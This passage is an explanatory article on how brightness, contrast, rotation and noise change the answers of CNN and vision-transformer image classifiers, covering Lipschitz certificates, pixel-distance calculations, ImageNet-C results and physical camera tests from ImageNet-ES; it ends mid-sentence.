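# How lighting, rotation and texture noise affect CNN and vision-transformer image classifiers, and whether Lipschitz assumptions hold

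## What do CNNs and vision transformers compute, and what does a Lipschitz assumption say about them?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Most are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numbers (the weights) learned from labelled examples. The two main families are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the picture into patches and mix information between them. Both can change their answer when someone dims the picture, turns it by a few degrees or adds fine-grained noise, even if a person would barely notice the difference. Many guarantees and safety arguments assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

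### From pixels to a label

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for this research, has 1,000 classes, and networks usually take its images at 224 × 224 pixels. With a red, green and blue value for each pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and form a vector x. The pixel distance, or ℓ2 distance, between two pictures is the Euclidean distance between their vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding values.

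The network computes one raw score per class from x, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. Logits of 7, 3 and 1 become about 98%, 2% and a fraction of a percent. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, leave it out of their analysis of when a prediction can flip. They use the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin in the example is 4 if the first class is correct, and a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

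### Inside a CNN

The basic operation of a CNN is convolution. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and often 3 × 3, across the picture. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with large values wherever the picture resembles the filter. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, write convolution as a matrix. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 4 × 4 input, the matrix has four rows of sixteen entries, and each row contains the same nine weights in shifted positions, with zeros elsewhere. Convolution is therefore a linear map, which makes its Lipschitz constant easy to define. Between convolutions, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

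A convolution applies the same filter across the whole picture, so shifting the picture shifts the feature map by the same amount, except near the borders. This property is called translation equivariance. Convolution is not equivariant to rotation, because a filter that responds to vertical edges responds differently when the edges tilt.

CNNs also shrink their feature maps. One way is a stride of two, which moves the filter two positions at a time and halves the map's width and height. Another is pooling, which replaces each small window with its maximum or average. Dumoulin and Visin note that pooling gives some invariance to small shifts.

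ResNet-50 shows how the parts of a CNN fit together. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, and robustness researchers still use it as a reference point. Its first layer applies 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels with stride two, which reduces the image from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112. Max pooling reduces that to 56 × 56. Four groups of convolutions follow, at 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side, with more feature maps at each stage. The network then averages each map to a single number, and a last linear layer turns those averages into 1,000 logits. Every few layers, a shortcut adds the block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. Later CNNs look rather different. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) starts from a ResNet-50 and adopts transformer design choices one by one, except for attention. The resulting ConvNeXt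 can outperform Swin, the transformer it is modelled on, so a comparison of "CNNs" with "transformers" depends a good deal on which CNN one picks.

### Inside a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to patches of an image instead of words. A 224 × 224 image divides into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each represented by 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token. Attention ignores the order of its inputs, so the network adds a learned position encoding to each token. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a heuristic container for information about the whole image.

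The tokens then go through self-attention. Learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from each token. The dot product of a token's query with every token's key gives a set of scores, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the token's new content is the weighted average of all the values. The model computes several such averages in parallel. After attention, a small two-layer network processes each token separately. Both steps have shortcut connections, as in a ResNet. The base model repeats the two steps twelve times, and a final layer then computes the logits from the class token.

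A vision transformer differs from a CNN in two ways that bear on sensitivity. The first is self-attention. A CNN combines neighbouring values using weights that stay fixed after training, but in self-attention the weights depend on the picture, so input values multiply other input values. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues on networks with built-in bounds, explains that the layer's slope therefore has no upper limit when inputs are unrestricted. The second is layer normalisation, which comes before each step and rescales every token by its own mean and spread. Batch normalisation, the usual choice in ResNets, is a fixed linear rescaling at test time because it uses averages stored during training.

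A ViT's architecture also builds in far fewer assumptions about images than a CNN's. Its position encodings start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the best CNNs of the time. Anyone comparing the robustness of the two families therefore has to check what data each network was trained on.

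### Counting changed answers

The simplest test of a classifier's sensitivity is to perturb some images and measure how its predictions change. Every perturbation has a parameter that sets its strength, such as degrees of rotation or an offset added to the brightness. At a given strength, the accuracy drop is the share of images classified correctly before the perturbation minus the share classified correctly after it. The share of changed predictions is the fraction of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not either prediction is correct. These two measures can differ a lot. If 5 images in 100 go from right to wrong and 3 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, but at least 8 predictions have changed.

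A stricter measure, worst-case accuracy, counts a picture as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly at every setting in a range, such as every angle between −10 and 10 degrees. Suppose each of ten angles causes errors on a different four pictures out of a hundred. Average accuracy then falls by four points, while worst-case accuracy falls by forty. Even forty probably underestimates the loss, since testers try a finite list of angles and the classifier may fail in between.

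The most widely used test set of this kind is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
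| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions in all. The protocol discourages training on these corruptions, and researchers who do so anyway should state it. For one corruption type, the corruption error adds up the network's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN:

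CE = (sum of the network's errors at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's errors at severities 1 to 5)

Dividing each error by AlexNet's keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average, since fog hides an object more than extra brightness does. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruption types, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in the original tests.

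That figure also depends on accuracy on clean pictures, because a network that makes fewer errors on those tends to make fewer on corrupted ones too, even if corruption adds just as many errors. So Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted error before dividing. By that measure they found negligible progress from AlexNet to ResNet, despite the large gain in accuracy.

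ImageNet-C contains lighting changes and noise but no rotation. Rotation appears in the companion set, ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences in which each frame slightly alters the one before. ImageNet-P measures flip probability, the fraction of consecutive frame pairs in which the top label changes. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean frame instead. Both benchmarks measure average behaviour on perturbations chosen in advance, and neither bounds a classifier's behaviour on other perturbations.

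### Lipschitz constants and the slope of a network

A Lipschitz constant does cover the rest, if one can find it. Write f(x) for the vector of logits. The function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where the bars denote Euclidean length. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. If it is 20, two pictures at pixel distance 0.1 have logit vectors at most 2 apart. Strictly speaking only the logits can have this property. Brau and colleagues point out that the label itself jumps at the boundary between two classes, so no classifier with more than one possible answer is Lipschitz, and the phrase "a Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for one whose scores are.

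The definition above is global because it covers all inputs, the vast majority of which look like television static. A local Lipschitz constant restricts x and x′ to a region, typically a small ball around one picture, so it is never larger than the global constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats computing even the local constant exactly as feasible only for very small networks. For larger networks, the realistic aim is a Lipschitz bound, a number provably at least as large as the constant.

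L can also be expressed through derivatives. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input value, so for ImageNet it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Its norm (the largest singular value) at a given input is the greatest factor by which the network stretches a tiny change to that input. Between x and x′, the logits move by at most the distance between the two inputs times the largest Jacobian norm on the straight line joining them. Conversely, L must be at least as large as the Jacobian norm at any point. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the supremum of the Jacobian norm over all inputs, provided that the set of inputs contains the straight line between any two of its members, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) set out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. *Exactly Computing the Local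 Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) handles these with a generalised Jacobian, built from the limits of derivatives at nearby points.

Because nobody can check every input, Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, take the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of images, which gives a lower bound on L. Doing this for all of ImageNet would take almost as much computation as training the network again, so they used subsets.

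### From a constant to a certificate

A certificate is a proof that the predicted class cannot change within a stated set of perturbations. Given L, it takes a few lines. Add a perturbation δ to the picture. The logit vector moves by at most L·‖δ‖. For a movement of fixed length, the most damaging direction is the one in which the correct class falls and a rival rises by equal amounts. Each then moves by the length divided by √2, so the gap between them closes by √2 times the length. Hence

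new margin ≥ old margin − √2 · L · ‖δ‖

and the prediction is safe as long as ‖δ‖ stays below margin / (√2 · L). Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result, along with a variant that bounds each difference between two logits separately.

With a margin of 4 and L = 20, the radius is 4 / (1.414 × 20), or about 0.14. No perturbation smaller than that, whether from a camera or an attacker, can change the classifier's answer. This radius allows a change of about 36 of the usual 255 brightness steps in one colour value of one pixel, but less than a tenth of a step per value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values.

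The radius is a lower bound, so the true distance to the nearest flip may be much larger. A local constant can give a larger radius, but only within the region where the constant holds. If that region extends 0.1 from a picture, the constant certifies nothing beyond 0.1. The proof also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction is also certified to stay the same within the radius.

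The inequality also works in reverse, so a flip found in a counting test gives a lower bound on the maximum slope, L. If a picture with margin 4 flips at pixel distance 0.05, then L must be at least 4 / (1.414 × 0.05), or roughly 57, and an assumed value of 20 is too low.

Multiplying all the logits by ten makes every difference between outputs ten times larger, so L goes from 20 to 200 and the margin from 4 to 40. The order of the classes stays the same for every picture, and the radius is still 0.14. Only the softmax probabilities change, in the earlier example from 98% to almost exactly 100%. Practitioners routinely shrink the logits instead, dividing them by a "temperature" so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy, and Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, show that this leaves the certified radius unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention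 to your loss*, show that dividing any network with a finite constant L by L gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the same predictions and the same robustness. A low constant therefore does not guarantee a simple or sensible decision boundary. They trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, after assigning the labels at random.

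A Lipschitz constant and its margins therefore mean very little without each other. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) notes that ordinary training increases logit margins without necessarily moving the decision boundary further from the picture.

### Three claims in one phrase

When someone writes that "the classifier is Lipschitz", they may mean any of the following:

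1. A finite constant exists.
2. The constant is small enough, relative to the margins, to be useful.
3. A change that looks small to a person is small in pixel distance.

Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, and this includes standard CNNs. But if that constant were a trillion, a certificate derived from it would cover only changes too small for a camera to produce. An infinite constant doesn't prove that a network is fragile in use either, because the inputs where its output changes most sharply may be far from any photograph.

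How useful a Lipschitz guarantee is depends on the perturbation and on how tight the available bound is. A radius of 0.14 may be large enough for one kind of change and far too small for another. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the individual layers gives a bound with little compute, but Brau and colleagues call that bound "overly pessimistic" for networks trained in the normal way.

The claim about appearance concerns how people see images, not the network, and it is easy to overlook because "small" can describe either the pixel distance or the visible change. Certificates of this kind hold in pixel distance, so anyone who relies on them for rotation or lighting also needs pixel distance to agree, at least roughly, with what people regard as a minor change. There is no general reason why it should. If a fine checkerboard of single black and white pixels is shifted sideways by one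 pixel, it looks the same to a viewer, but all 150,528 values switch between 0 and 1. The pixel distance is about 388, the largest possible between two images of this size.

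## How far do lighting, rotation and texture noise move an image in pixel space?

Turning a camera by one degree or raising the brightness by a tenth changes a single number, the perturbation parameter. The network's Lipschitz constant applies to changes in all 150,528 pixel values. To connect the two, treat each perturbation as a map T that takes the parameter θ and returns an image. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the network f, and K is that of T, then

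‖f(T(θ)) − f(T(θ′))‖ ≤ L · K · |θ − θ′|

This is again the layer-by-layer product, with T as an extra first layer. K is a distance in pixel space per unit of the parameter, such as per degree, and it usually depends on the image.

The product L · K is only an upper bound. A network that begins by subtracting each picture's mean brightness returns the same logits at every brightness offset, however large L · K is. So a classifier can be robust even when K is large, but the larger K is, the smaller L has to be for a certificate in pixel distance to cover the perturbation.

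For scale, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes 36/255, or about 0.141, as a widely used radius for Lipschitz certificates. Research on randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by majority vote over noisy copies of it, often uses a radius of 1.

### Lighting

Adding an offset b to every value moves a picture a pixel distance of |b| · √150,528, or 388 · |b|, so K is 388 for every picture. An offset of 0.1 moves it 38.8, about 275 times the radius 36/255.

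The offset has to be below 0.00036 to stay inside that radius. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per value, 0.0039 apart, so the smallest uniform brightening they can store has a pixel distance of 1.52, almost eleven times the radius. Rounding to those levels also breaks Lipschitz continuity in the strict sense, because the stored image doesn't change until the offset reaches half a level, and then every value jumps at once. But rounding adds at most 0.76 to the distance from the original picture.

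Clipping replaces values above 1 with 1 and values below 0 with 0, so it never moves two values further apart. If 30% of a picture's values are already at 1 and the rest are below 0.9, adding 0.1 to every value moves the picture by 32.5 with clipping and 38.8 without it.

How far a contrast change moves a picture depends on how contrast is defined. *TSS* (2020), a paper on certificates for transformed images, combines brightness and contrast as e^k · (x + b), which adds an offset b and then multiplies by a positive factor e^k. With b at zero and a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, raising k from 0 to 0.1 moves a picture by about 20. The slope with respect to k equals the length of the transformed picture, so without clipping it grows exponentially with k and has no upper limit. Clipping values at 1 keeps the slope from exceeding 388, because only values below 1 can still grow. Photo editors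 often stretch values away from the picture's mean instead. If the values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a 10% stretch moves the picture by only 9.7.

Gamma correction raises each pixel value x to a power γ, and a γ below 1 brightens the dark areas most. Its slope with respect to x, which is different from its slope with respect to γ, is γ · x^(γ−1). When γ is below 1, this slope becomes infinite at black. With γ = 0.5, a value of 0.0001 becomes 0.01, so its difference from black grows a hundredfold. If a camera applies such a curve before the network receives the image, no finite Lipschitz constant bounds how much the logits change with the sensor readings, even if the network itself has one.

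The slope in γ, by contrast, measures how far a given picture moves as γ changes. Its magnitude, |x^γ · ln x|, is largest at ln x = −1/γ, where it equals 1/(eγ), or 0.37 for γ = 1. So K is finite as long as γ stays above some positive minimum. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.9 moves a 224 × 224 picture by at most 15.

### A sharp edge has no Lipschitz constant

Rotating a 224 × 224 picture by one degree about its centre moves a corner by about 2.8 pixels and the middle of a side by about 2. *A Study of Image Analysis with Tangent Distance* (2014) shows that the rate at which pixel values change as a picture is transformed is proportional to the picture's spatial derivatives, which measure how quickly brightness changes from point to point. Rotation therefore hardly changes a patch of clear sky, but the derivative is infinite at a perfectly sharp edge.

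Consider an ideal picture that is black on the left and white on the right, with the boundary running through the centre. Turning it by θ sweeps out two thin triangles, and every value inside them flips between 0 and 1. With sides of 224 pixels, the triangles have a combined area of 12,544 · tan θ pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so

distance = √(3 · 12,544 · tan θ) ≈ 194 · √θ

for small angles in radians. The changed area grows in proportion to the angle, so the distance grows like the square root of the angle. When the angle shrinks by a factor of 100, the distance shrinks only by a factor of 10. The ratio of distance to angle rises without limit as the angle approaches zero, and no finite K exists.

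Donoho and Grimes, in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, worked out the same law for a black disk sliding across a white background. They also showed that when a picture with edges slides any distance, however short, it traces a path of infinite length through pixel space. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, extended the argument to any parameter that moves edges and showed that no relabelling of the parameter removes the problem. Moving a lamp would have the same effect if it moved a hard-edged shadow.

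The turning edge does satisfy a weaker condition, the Hölder condition with α = 1/2. A Hölder condition bounds the change in output by a constant times |x − y|^α, and the Lipschitz condition is the case α = 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Rudolf Lipschitz's original inequality of 1864 had the general form now called a Hölder condition.

### What the pixel grid repairs

A stored picture has finitely many pixels, so its edges can't be infinitely sharp. To rotate the picture, software calculates where each output pixel came from in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, with weights that change linearly as the point moves. This turns a jump from black to white into a ramp one pixel wide.

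Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, prove a lemma about this for GeoRobust, their tool for finding the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling. For a given image and given parameter ranges, the derivative of a geometric transformation with bilinear sampling is bounded with respect to each parameter. The proof multiplies two slopes:

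- As the sampled point moves along one axis, the pixel value changes by a weighted average of differences between neighbouring pixels. Those differences are at most 1, so the value changes by at most 1 per pixel of movement.
- The point's coordinates change by at most the picture's width or height per unit of each entry in the transformation matrix.

For a scaling factor, the bound on one pixel value is the image's width plus its height, which is 448 for a 224 × 224 image.

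Bilinear interpolation has a Lipschitz constant because it is continuous as well as having a bounded derivative. Nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies the closest pixel, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, but its values jump, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, where they write each pixel as a single function of the geometric parameters, the contrast factor and the brightness offset. This function has kinks where the sampled point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, but it is Lipschitz continuous, and the largest slope away from the kinks gives a valid constant for each parameter.

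For the black-and-white picture, the grid changes the numbers as follows:

| Rotation | Distance, ideal edge | Distance per degree | Distance, 224 × 224 grid | Distance per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 25.6 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 0.01° | 2.56 | 256 | 0.29 | 29 |
| 0.0001° | 0.256 | 2,560 | 0.0029 | 29 |

At one degree the pixel grid makes little difference. Wakin and colleagues likewise note that the irregular behaviour persists in pixelated images down to the finest scale. Below about half a degree, where even the ends of the edge move by less than a pixel, the distance becomes proportional to the angle and K levels off at 29 per degree. For this one edge, the distance reaches the radius of 36/255 after a turn of 0.005 degrees, which moves a corner by about a seventieth of a pixel.

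Photographs contain many edges, and the worst case is far higher. Applying the slope argument to rotation and adding up all 150,528 values limits K to at most about 880 per degree for any picture. The checkerboard of single black and white pixels comes close, at about 820 per degree as it starts to turn. But two pictures of this size are never more than 388 apart, so the general bound adds no information for turns of half a degree or more.

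The constant also grows with resolution. On a 448 × 448 grid, the single edge has a K of 83 per degree instead of 29, and the general bound quadruples to about 3,500. Part of that growth comes from the larger number of pixels, but the greatest possible distance between two images only doubles. Both figures more than double, so the problem of the ideal edge returns as the grid gets finer.

Blurring the picture by a fixed amount avoids this. Wakin and colleagues show that Gaussian smoothing makes the family of images differentiable, and for a straight edge the slope is then inversely proportional to the square root of the blur width. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) still uses this smoothing, and divides distances by a reference distance so that they stay finite as the blur shrinks to zero.

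Interpolation also blurs the image, so a digital rotation changes more than the image's orientation. *TSS* points out that rotating an image by 15 degrees twice gives a different result from rotating it by 30 degrees once, because two rotations interpolate the image twice. Some of the pixel distance in a rotation test, and possibly some of the classifier's errors, comes from this blurring.

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to large movements. In the sliding-disk example in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk, 2011), the distance stops growing once the old and new positions no longer overlap, so shifts of two and ten diameters produce the same distance. *Manitest* (2015), which proposes a way to measure classifiers' invariance, gives an example in which the ℓ2 distance fails to rank a smaller transformation as closer to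 the original than a larger one. Because the distance levels off, it hides the difference between moderate and severe rotations, even though the square-root law makes tiny ones look large.

### Noise of the same length

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every value. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the squared changes average 0.01, and the noise has a length of about 0.1 · √150,528 = 38.8, the same as a brightness offset of 0.1. Because the image has so many values, nearly every draw has a length between 38.6 and 39.0.

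When one fixed draw of noise is scaled up or down, K is 388 per unit of standard deviation, the same as for brightness. But many different images share the same standard deviation, and two independent draws at the same setting give images about 55 apart, so a guarantee against noise has to cover a whole region around the original image. A ball in pixel distance suits noise better than it suits rotation or lighting, where varying a single parameter traces a thin curve.

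The offset and the noise have equal lengths but point in nearly perpendicular directions, and even simple filters affect them differently. A 3 × 3 average keeps the whole offset and cancels two thirds of the noise. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, as an edge detector does, removes the offset and amplifies the noise.

Patterned noise lies between these cases, depending on its spatial frequency, which is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Vertical stripes with an amplitude of 0.141 also have a pixel distance of 38.8, whether there are 4 cycles or 100. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) change in each filter's output:

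| Perturbation, each at pixel distance 38.8 | 3 × 3 average | Difference between horizontal neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Stripes, 4 cycles | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.141 |
| Stripes, 100 cycles | 0.030 | 0.197 |

The fine stripes change the edge filter's output about 18 times as much as the broad ones. A trained network contains thousands of filters with nonlinear steps between them, so we can't infer its response from this table. But pixel distance alone can't predict which of the four perturbations will change its answer. A Lipschitz constant has to allow for the worst direction, which may not resemble any of the four.

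### Small to the eye, large in pixels

For a certificate to cover a brightness offset of 0.1 when the margin is 4, L must be below 4 / (√2 · 38.8), or about 0.07. Rescaling the logits changes L and the margin together, so this limit on L depends on the logit scale. At any scale, the classifier must give the same label to every image within a distance of 38.8, and for some photographs no accurate classifier can do this.

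Suppose we replace an object that fills a 60 × 60 patch with an object of another class and keep the background the same. The patch holds 10,800 values. If they change by 0.35 in root-mean-square terms, as they would for two unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.25, the two images are 0.35 · √10,800 ≈ 36 apart. The original is then closer to the image of the other object than to a slightly brightened copy of itself. A certificate of radius 38.8 around the original would force the classifier to give both objects the same label, regardless of its design or training.

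The assumption that small-looking changes are also small in pixel distance fails before any network is involved. The transformations are still mostly continuous, since on a fixed grid with bilinear interpolation, and with gamma kept away from zero, they have finite Lipschitz constants until the software rounds the result. A guarantee for lighting or rotation can still exist, but it has to bound the classifier's response along the curve of images that the perturbation produces, because a ball wide enough to contain that curve can also contain pictures of something else.

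## How much do lighting changes alter the classifier's answer?

Classifiers tolerate a uniform brightness change far better than one would expect from its pixel distance. The smallest uniform brightening that an ordinary image file can store lies outside the common certified radius of 36/255, but one of the strongest recent networks loses only about one percentage point of accuracy when software changes the brightness of its test pictures. The same network loses ten to fifteen points when a camera takes the pictures, and an ordinary ResNet-50 loses more than fifty points with the camera on automatic settings.

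### Brightness and contrast changed in software

Hendrycks and Dietterich published their ImageNet-C figures in 2019, before vision transformers, so the figures cover only CNNs. Corruption error is a network's error on corrupted images divided by AlexNet's, and it is easier to interpret alongside the same ratio for clean images. The VGG networks here are plain stacks of convolutions that predate ResNet.

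| Errors as a percentage of AlexNet's | Clean | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 71 | 75 | 86 |
| VGG-19 | 63 | 68 | 80 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 59 | 61 | 74 |
| ResNet-18 | 69 | 69 | 78 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 57 | 71 |

The newer networks keep nearly all of their lead over AlexNet when brightness changes, but ResNet-50 loses about a third of its lead when contrast is reduced. The ratios don't give the error rates directly, but they do allow a lower bound. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean pictures and presumably does no better at low contrast, so ResNet-50 must misclassify at least 31% of low-contrast pictures, compared with 24% of clean ones. The scores also combine five severities, so a network whose accuracy drops sharply only at the strongest setting can score the same as one that declines steadily.

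Contrast loss should do more damage than a brightness offset because it shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels that form outlines and textures. A brightness offset leaves those differences unchanged until pixel values start to clip. Rounding makes part of the contrast loss permanent, since at a tenth of the original contrast, 256 brightness levels are reduced to about 26. ImageNet-C also stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which can remove more of the faint detail.

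Pixel distance does not measure how much of a picture's content a change removes. If a picture's values have a standard deviation of 0.25, replacing it with uniform grey moves it a distance of 97 and removes all its content. Adding 0.25 to every value moves it the same distance but, without clipping, preserves all the content.

But contrast isn't always the more harmful of the two. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two large pre-trained vision transformers in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and classifies a picture by finding the label whose text representation is most similar to the picture's. Meta's DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabelled images, and a single trained layer on top of it produces the class scores.

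| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Clean | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g/14 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 |

Here brightness changes lower the score more than contrast changes do. The same is true on Food101, a set of food photographs, where CLIP loses 3.6 points to brightness and 1.1 to contrast. The ranking depends on how much each test changes each setting, and there is no natural way to equate a brightness offset with a contrast factor. These figures are also averages over a range of settings, so the strongest changes may lower the score considerably more.

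Liu and colleagues also measured how far a picture's embedding, the network's output vector, moves under these changes. They scaled all embeddings to length 1 and took the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of every version of a picture. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this radius grew. CLIP's vision transformers had smaller radii than its ResNets of similar size on all nine perturbations tested, including brightness and contrast.

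### Photographs of a screen

The light that reaches a camera from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects, so halving the illumination halves both the sensor's readings and the differences between them. Dimming is therefore closer to reducing contrast than to subtracting the same amount from every pixel. The camera may compensate with a longer exposure or more amplification, but both have side effects.

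Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tested this with a real camera. They displayed 2,000 pictures from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a large screen in a blacked-out room and photographed them 202,000 times. The resulting dataset is called ImageNet-ES. Two ceiling lamps were either on or off. For the 1,000 test pictures, the camera used 27 combinations of three settings:

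- ISO, the amplification of the sensor signal, at 250, 2,000 or 16,000
- shutter speed, at 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1000 of a second
- aperture, the width of the lens opening, at f/5, f/9 or f/16

The recorded signal would be about 160,000 times as large in the brightest combination as in the darkest if the sensor had no upper limit. The researchers also took five shots of each picture on automatic exposure under each lamp condition.

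*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse. This dataset contains 192,000 photographs of the 1,000 test pictures, this time printed on A4 sheets, which, unlike a screen, only reflect light. The prints were lit in six ways that differ in strength and direction.

The table gives accuracy in percent on both datasets. The "27 settings" columns are averages over the manual combinations, and "best setting" is the combination with the highest accuracy.

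| Network | Original pictures | Screen, automatic | Screen, 27 settings | Screen, best setting | Prints, automatic | Prints, 27 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-152 (CNN) | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 | 21.9 | 14.2 |
| EfficientNet-B3 (CNN) | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 | 33.6 | 21.4 |
| SwinV2-B (transformer) | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
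| OpenCLIP-h (ViT) | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g (ViT) | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

The first four networks were trained on ImageNet alone, while OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far larger collections. The networks' accuracy differs by about 8 points on the original pictures, but with automatic exposure it differs by 52 points for the screen and 45 for the prints, so clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under real lighting. The type of network doesn't determine accuracy under real lighting either. EfficientNet-B3, a CNN with 12 million weights, beat SwinV2-B, a transformer with 88 million, in four of the five photograph columns and trailed it only at the best setting.

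Most of ResNet-50's 54-point loss on the automatic setting must come from the exposure. Photographing a screen could also spoil a picture, through the screen's pixels or the camera's colours, but in the best-setting column ResNet-50 loses only 6 points compared with the originals.

For ResNet-50 with the lamps on, accuracy averaged 79.0% over the five best camera settings and 4.5% over the five worst. Switching the lamps on or off had a much smaller effect. It changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, depending on the network, and by at most 18.2 points at any fixed manual setting.

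Most of the networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting. A plausible but untested explanation is that the dark room caused the camera to overexpose the bright screen. The results on prints are consistent with this, since every network did better on them with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting.

### Photographs of prints

Lighting is only part of the reason the print figures are much lower. Baek and colleagues computed an ideal score, which counts a picture as correct if the network classifies it correctly in at least one of the 27 settings. ResNet-50 scores 63.1%, so under a typical lighting condition it misclassifies more than a third of the pictures at every setting. Printing itself may have reduced accuracy somewhat, and many of the settings were too dark for a surface that emits no light. At a randomly chosen setting with the shutter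 at 1/1000 of a second, ResNet-18 classified 42.5% of the screen photographs correctly but only 0.6% of the print photographs, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

Moving and dimming the lamps changes CLIP's accuracy by less than five percentage points when the camera sets its exposure automatically. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy across the six lighting conditions ranges from 34.9% to 39.4% for the ViT-B/16 version and from 15.5% to 18.3% for the ResNet-50 version. The ViT version scores 87.6% on the original pictures, so it loses about fifty points under every lighting condition.

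### Digital tests don't predict the physical ones

ResNet-50 finds ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES about equally hard. In one experiment by Baek and colleagues, a version fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary pictures scored 51.0% on the first and 49.6% on the second. But training that helps with one doesn't necessarily help with the other:

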